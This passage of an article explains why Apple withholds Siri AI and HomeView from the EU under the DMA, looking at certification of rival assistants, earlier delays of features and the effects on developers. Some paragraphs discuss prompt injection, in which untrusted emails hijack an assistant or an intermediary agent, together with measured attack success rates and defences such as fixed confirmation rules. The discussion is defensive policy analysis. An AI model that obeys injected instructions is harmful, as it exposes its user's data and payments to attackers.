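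Apple seems to give users' understanding more weight when it plans its own product. According to the summary of AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026), Ternus said Apple would hold back tools that act more independently until it could be sure users truly understood the risks. If users can learn enough to accept those risks from Siri, it is hard to argue that they could never learn enough to accept them from a rival. Privacy groups are already trying to teach them. Four days after Siri AI's release, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published a guide to restricting it, Klosowski's *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* (2026).

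### Would vetting or an intermediary do better?

In July, the Commission allowed certification for five Android features, which answered part of Apple's complaint. Apple had objected in May that the draft read the integrity clause so narrowly that it was practically meaningless, and that Google would be unable to exclude a developer it knew was behaving badly. Under the final decision, according to Wolters Kluwer, Google can require assistants to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which would include prompt injection. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if there is consistent evidence of practices that could cause users immediate harm.

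The scheme leaves gaps. The live stream from a phone's microphone, camera and screen is not among the five restricted features, although the European Commission requires the same consent and awareness conditions that apply to Google. Vetting is better at catching dishonest developers than at catching weak models. Microsoft and xAI are established companies that might well pass a check of their policies, so a useful certificate would have to include test attacks on the assistant.

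Wolters Kluwer criticises the hardening requirement for lacking a measure that the Commission could check. But Apple's May response includes a chart that could supply one. The chart, from a public hacking competition, shows the share of attempted prompt injections that succeeded against each AI model. A certifier could set a maximum for that share and repeat the test as attacks change.

Apple's preferred safeguard, an intermediary such as the Trusted System Agent, follows the sound security principle of giving each app only the data it needs for the task. An attacker who hijacked Anna's assistant might then get her flight number but not her whole inbox.

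However, Apple describes the intermediary as "AI-native", so it would presumably use a language model too. It would also have to read the same untrusted emails, so an attacker could try to trick it. In the June talk, Apple's engineers recommended starting with fixed rules, such as requiring confirmation before every payment, because their guarantees are easier to check than a model's judgment. Apple could apply many such rules to rivals without first building an AI agent, though it would still need a way to limit what rivals can read.

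No safeguard here would remove the risk entirely, but Apple didn't hold Siri AI to that standard either. It released the assistant in much of the world while its engineers were describing prompt injection as unsolved. It would be fairer to require that a rival with the same access be no easier to hijack than Siri AI. That would mean measuring how often attacks on Siri AI succeed, and Apple could do this and publish the result without waiting for the Commission.

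## What has Apple said about bringing Siri AI and HomeView to the EU?

Apple has given no date for either product. In June it said it had no timeline for Siri AI on iPhones in the EU. In October it said it was working with the EU on a way forward, and it repeated this in November. This softer tone is weak evidence of progress. Some features that Apple previously held back in the EU arrived within months, but another was still missing almost two years after its release elsewhere.

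### From June to December

Apple's first and harshest statement, *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), accused regulators of an "extreme interpretation" of the law and mentioned twice that there was no timeline. Even so, software chief Craig Federighi said he hoped to bring Siri AI to the EU "eventually" and promised to keep talking to regulators "on a path forward".

On 30 June, Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, held a video call with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy. They were looking for a way to launch the assistant in the EU without breaching the DMA, according to Schwarzenbach's *Siri AI* (2026). Europa Press's *Apple y la Comisión Europea mantienen un "intercambio constructivo"* (2026) describes the purpose similarly.

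Both sides described the call as constructive. An EU spokesperson's description of it, an exchange "on topics of common interest, on which the work continues", does not mention Siri AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*, points out that neither side gave details of any agreement and concludes that they probably agreed on very little.

That seems right, because neither side changed its public position over the summer. By August the Commission was calling Apple's explanation incorrect on its website, and Lefebvre wrote that Apple was still telling anyone who would listen that the DMA was the obstacle. But the call shows that talks continued at the highest level after the public quarrel in June.

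In August, Apple announced new business terms for apps in the EU "following close collaboration with the European Commission". Apple and the Commission can therefore work together on one part of the DMA while arguing about another, though the app terms are a separate matter and reveal little else about Siri AI.

When Apple introduced HomeView, it said in a footnote that it was "working constructively with the EU". In June, Federighi had said that regulators were refusing to act constructively. Within hours of the HomeView announcement, mobiFlip's *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU* (2026) cited the word "constructively" as a reason for some hope, but said it was unclear whether HomeView would ever reach Germany.

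The softer tone may come partly from the format, since a footnote to a product announcement would be an unusual place for a dispute. Apple also didn't withdraw anything it had said in June. Federighi had already used the phrase "path forward" in his statement, and in October Apple promised only "an attempt" to find one. Thesis9 quotes AppleInsider's description of the wording as "at best optimistic".

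Apple repeated the sentence when sales began on 13 November. Three days later, MacRumors (2026) reported on a test version of iOS 27.3, the next iPhone software. The headline listed daily limits on Siri AI and upgrades through iCloud+, Apple's paid storage service, but no European launch. Thesis9 had found no public sign of a settlement by 19 November, when it last edited an article that it published on 5 December.

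Apple might avoid naming a date even if the talks were going well. When it postponed the more personal Siri in 2025, customers brought a class action over the delay. MacRumors reports that lawyers expect claimants to receive at least $61 per eligible iPhone. So Apple has good reason not to promise Siri AI by a particular month, especially when the date depends partly on a regulator.

### How long did earlier delays last?

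In June 2024, Apple withheld major features because of the DMA for the first time. In a statement quoted by the law firm Macfarlanes, it blamed "regulatory uncertainties" and said it didn't expect to release three features in the EU that year: Apple Intelligence, improvements to screen sharing, and iPhone Mirroring, which lets people operate their iPhone from a Mac.

Apple Intelligence reached US iPhones in late October 2024 and EU iPhones about five months later, with iOS 18.4. It isn't clear what ended the wait. The Next Web mentions months of negotiations, while *These Apple Features Aren't Available in the EU* (Milan, 2026) credits a version that complied with the DMA. Neither explains what Apple changed. Milan also notes that German language support began at the same time, so ordinary translation work may have caused part of the delay.

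EU users had a shorter wait for Live Translation, which translates conversations through AirPods, Apple's earphones. Apple released it outside the EU in September 2025 and in the EU that December, with iOS 26.2. *Apple is delaying its live translation for Europeans* (Chan, 2025) reports Apple's complaint that it had to spend extra time making new features comply with the rules. Milan reports that Apple attributed the delay to additional engineering work.

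Apple was also publicly attacking the DMA at the time. In a statement that September, Apple (2025) warned that the law exposed Europeans to harmful apps and complained that pornography apps had become available on the iPhone through other companies' marketplaces. It delivered Live Translation about three months later. The tone of Apple's statements therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether a fairly quick solution will follow.

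Other features were still unavailable in the EU when Milan compiled his list in June 2026. Apple says it has found no secure way to open iPhone Mirroring to other manufacturers' devices, and Meta has already asked for access to it. Apple also withholds two Maps features: Visited Places, which records where someone has been, and Preferred Routes, which warns about delays on a regular journey. Apple argues that the DMA could force it to share this location data with other companies' apps.

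| Feature | Release outside the EU | Release in the EU | Length of delay | What ended it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence on iPhone | October 2024 | Spring 2025, with iOS 18.4 | About five months | Unclear; accounts mention negotiations and a compliant version |
| Live Translation with AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025, with iOS 26.2 | About three months | Additional engineering work, according to Apple |
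| iPhone Mirroring | September 2024 | Still missing in June 2026 | At least 21 months | Not ended by June 2026 |
| Visited Places and Preferred Routes | September 2025 | Still missing in June 2026 | At least nine months | Not ended by June 2026 |
| Siri AI on iPhone | September 2026 | Still missing in early December 2026 | Nearly 12 weeks so far | Not ended |

Milan lists another gap, Tap to Share, a new iOS 27 feature for exchanging details with a shop's iPhone. It is unavailable in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein as well as the EU, and Apple has given no reason.

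So far, the wait for Siri AI has been no longer than the wait for Live Translation. But the obstacle looks more like the one for iPhone Mirroring, since Apple objects to giving other companies deep access to what is on the phone. Live Translation arrived after Apple's engineers had done extra work on it. After the Commission's refusal, Numerama reported that no engineers were working on opening Siri AI to competitors. If that is still true, the arrival of Live Translation is weak evidence that Siri AI will arrive too.

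Apple does have more to lose this time. Few people choose a phone because it remembers restaurants they have visited, but Siri AI is central to Apple's new software, and HomeView and the watch both depend on it. Apple loses more from Siri AI's absence in the EU with each new product that needs it.

*Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's Mark Gurman considers a delay of about five months the best case. *Siri AI* (Aymeric, 2026) adds that Gurman expects nothing before 2027 and possibly a much longer wait.

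Aymeric estimates an EU release in spring 2027, based on the five-month delay of Apple Intelligence. Five months from Siri AI's release on 14 September would be mid-February, and five months from Gurman's newsletter of 4 October would be early March. The estimate relies on only one earlier delay, and Apple hasn't confirmed it.

### Is HomeView the first device Apple has withheld?

The Apple Watch had already lost a function when AppleInsider wrote on 13 October that the dispute was affecting Apple's hardware for the first time. AppleInsider's claim is therefore too broad if taken literally.

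In the EU, an Apple Watch used to copy the Wi-Fi networks saved on its owner's iPhone. The EU wanted Apple to make this function available to other companies' devices by the end of 2025. Milan reports that Apple refused on privacy grounds and instead switched off the automatic transfer in the EU. Owners there now have to enter the password on the watch if their iPhone isn't nearby. The watch also didn't get Siri AI there in September.

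But people in the EU could still buy the watch. Thesis9 makes a narrower version of AppleInsider's claim, that the dispute has never before kept a whole device out of the EU, which is probably correct. Milan's list from June contains only software features. Such a list might have left out a device, but Apple sells so few kinds of device that Europeans would have noticed one missing. In Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Streit um KI-Datenschutz*, the German news agency dpa also treated HomeView as a new stage in the dispute.

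Europeans have waited for Apple hardware before. The first HomePod went on sale in the United States, Britain and Australia in February 2018 and reached Germany and France four months later, years before the DMA existed. HomeView is different because Apple links its absence to this dispute and can't tell customers when the wait will end.

### What would have to happen before HomeView goes on sale?

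For the HomeView that Apple advertises, Siri AI would have to come to iPhones or iPads in the EU. There are several ways this could happen:

- Apple could build access for rival assistants that satisfies the Commission, and then launch.
- The Commission could set out in detail what it would accept, which took about six months for Android, and Apple would still have to build the result.
- Apple could win its court case over the earlier iPhone decisions on grounds that also help it with assistants.
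- EU legislators could change the law, which would probably be slow.

It is hard to put a date on any of these. If Apple began work on its proposed intermediary in December 2026 and needed all 18 months it had asked for, it would finish in June 2028. This estimate is pessimistic because some of the access could be ready sooner and Apple may have already started.

There would probably be some warning before an EU launch. Apple usually gives developers a test version of new iPhone software some weeks before the public gets it, and Apple Intelligence appeared on EU iPhones that way in February 2025. Siri AI working on an EU iPhone in a test version would be much better evidence of a coming launch than another statement about constructive talks.

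HomeView would then need more languages for most of the EU, though Apple could start in Ireland and Malta with the existing English version. France, Spain and Portugal look like the next candidates, because Siri AI already supports their languages on the iPhone and Apple would only have to extend that support to the display. Germany might wait longer, since Apple had announced no German version by the November launch.

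Apple would also have to be ready for makers of rival displays to ask for the same iPhone access that HomeView uses, and it would have to set a price in euros. HomeView and the new Apple TV both cost $299 in the US. Schock reports a German price of 349 euros for the Apple TV, so HomeView might well cost about the same there.

Apple could avoid much of this by selling a reduced HomeView that doesn't need Siri AI on the phone, but it has shown no sign of wanting to.

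### What does the delay mean for developers in the EU?

The delay also affects app developers in the EU, including those whose customers live outside it. In June, Apple warned that these developers could neither use Siri AI's new app features on an iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch nor test their own apps with them there.

Suppose a small company in Munich sells a recipe app in the United States and wants American users to be able to say, "Find that soup I saved last week." The company uses App Intents, Apple's system for telling Siri which actions an app offers. Its developers can check that the app returns the right soup when it receives a request. But they can't check on their own iPhones whether Siri AI understands the sentence, picks their app, and asks a sensible question if the user saved two soups.

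The developer Noel133708 raised this problem on Apple's forum in *Supported end-to-end testing route for EU-based developers targeting Siri AI*, explaining that simulators and automated tests cover parts of the work but can't replace testing the whole process on a real device. The developer asked whether Apple offered or planned remote access to suitable devices, a special testing mode or anything similar, and stressed that they were not asking for a way around the regional restrictions.

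An Apple engineer answered with a link to the form for requesting interoperability with iOS and iPadOS in the EU. The form doesn't really answer the question, because the developer wanted to know how to test an app with a feature that Apple already offers to developers in other countries. Requests through that form also have a poor record.

EU developers can still write the code for Siri AI features and test parts of it, so Milan overstates the restriction in writing that they can't build these features at all. Apple's restriction also doesn't cover the Mac, so a company whose app has a Mac version can test that version with Siri AI. That would catch many mistakes, but not those that occur only on a phone or a watch.

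A developer in the EU might not be able to test Siri AI even by taking a phone to Switzerland. Milan explains that Apple decides who gets the withheld Maps features by the region of the user's Apple account, not the phone's location. If Apple treats Siri AI the same way, crossing the border won't help. Larger companies can ask colleagues in London or New York to do the testing, but a developer working alone has to find a tester abroad or release the feature without having seen it work.

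This puts European developers at a disadvantage against competitors in Britain, who can test on their own phones. It could also make a later EU launch less impressive. If developers of local apps, such as a Dutch train app or a Polish banking app, have been unable to test with Siri AI, fewer of those apps are likely to work well with it on the first day, which HomeView owners would notice too.
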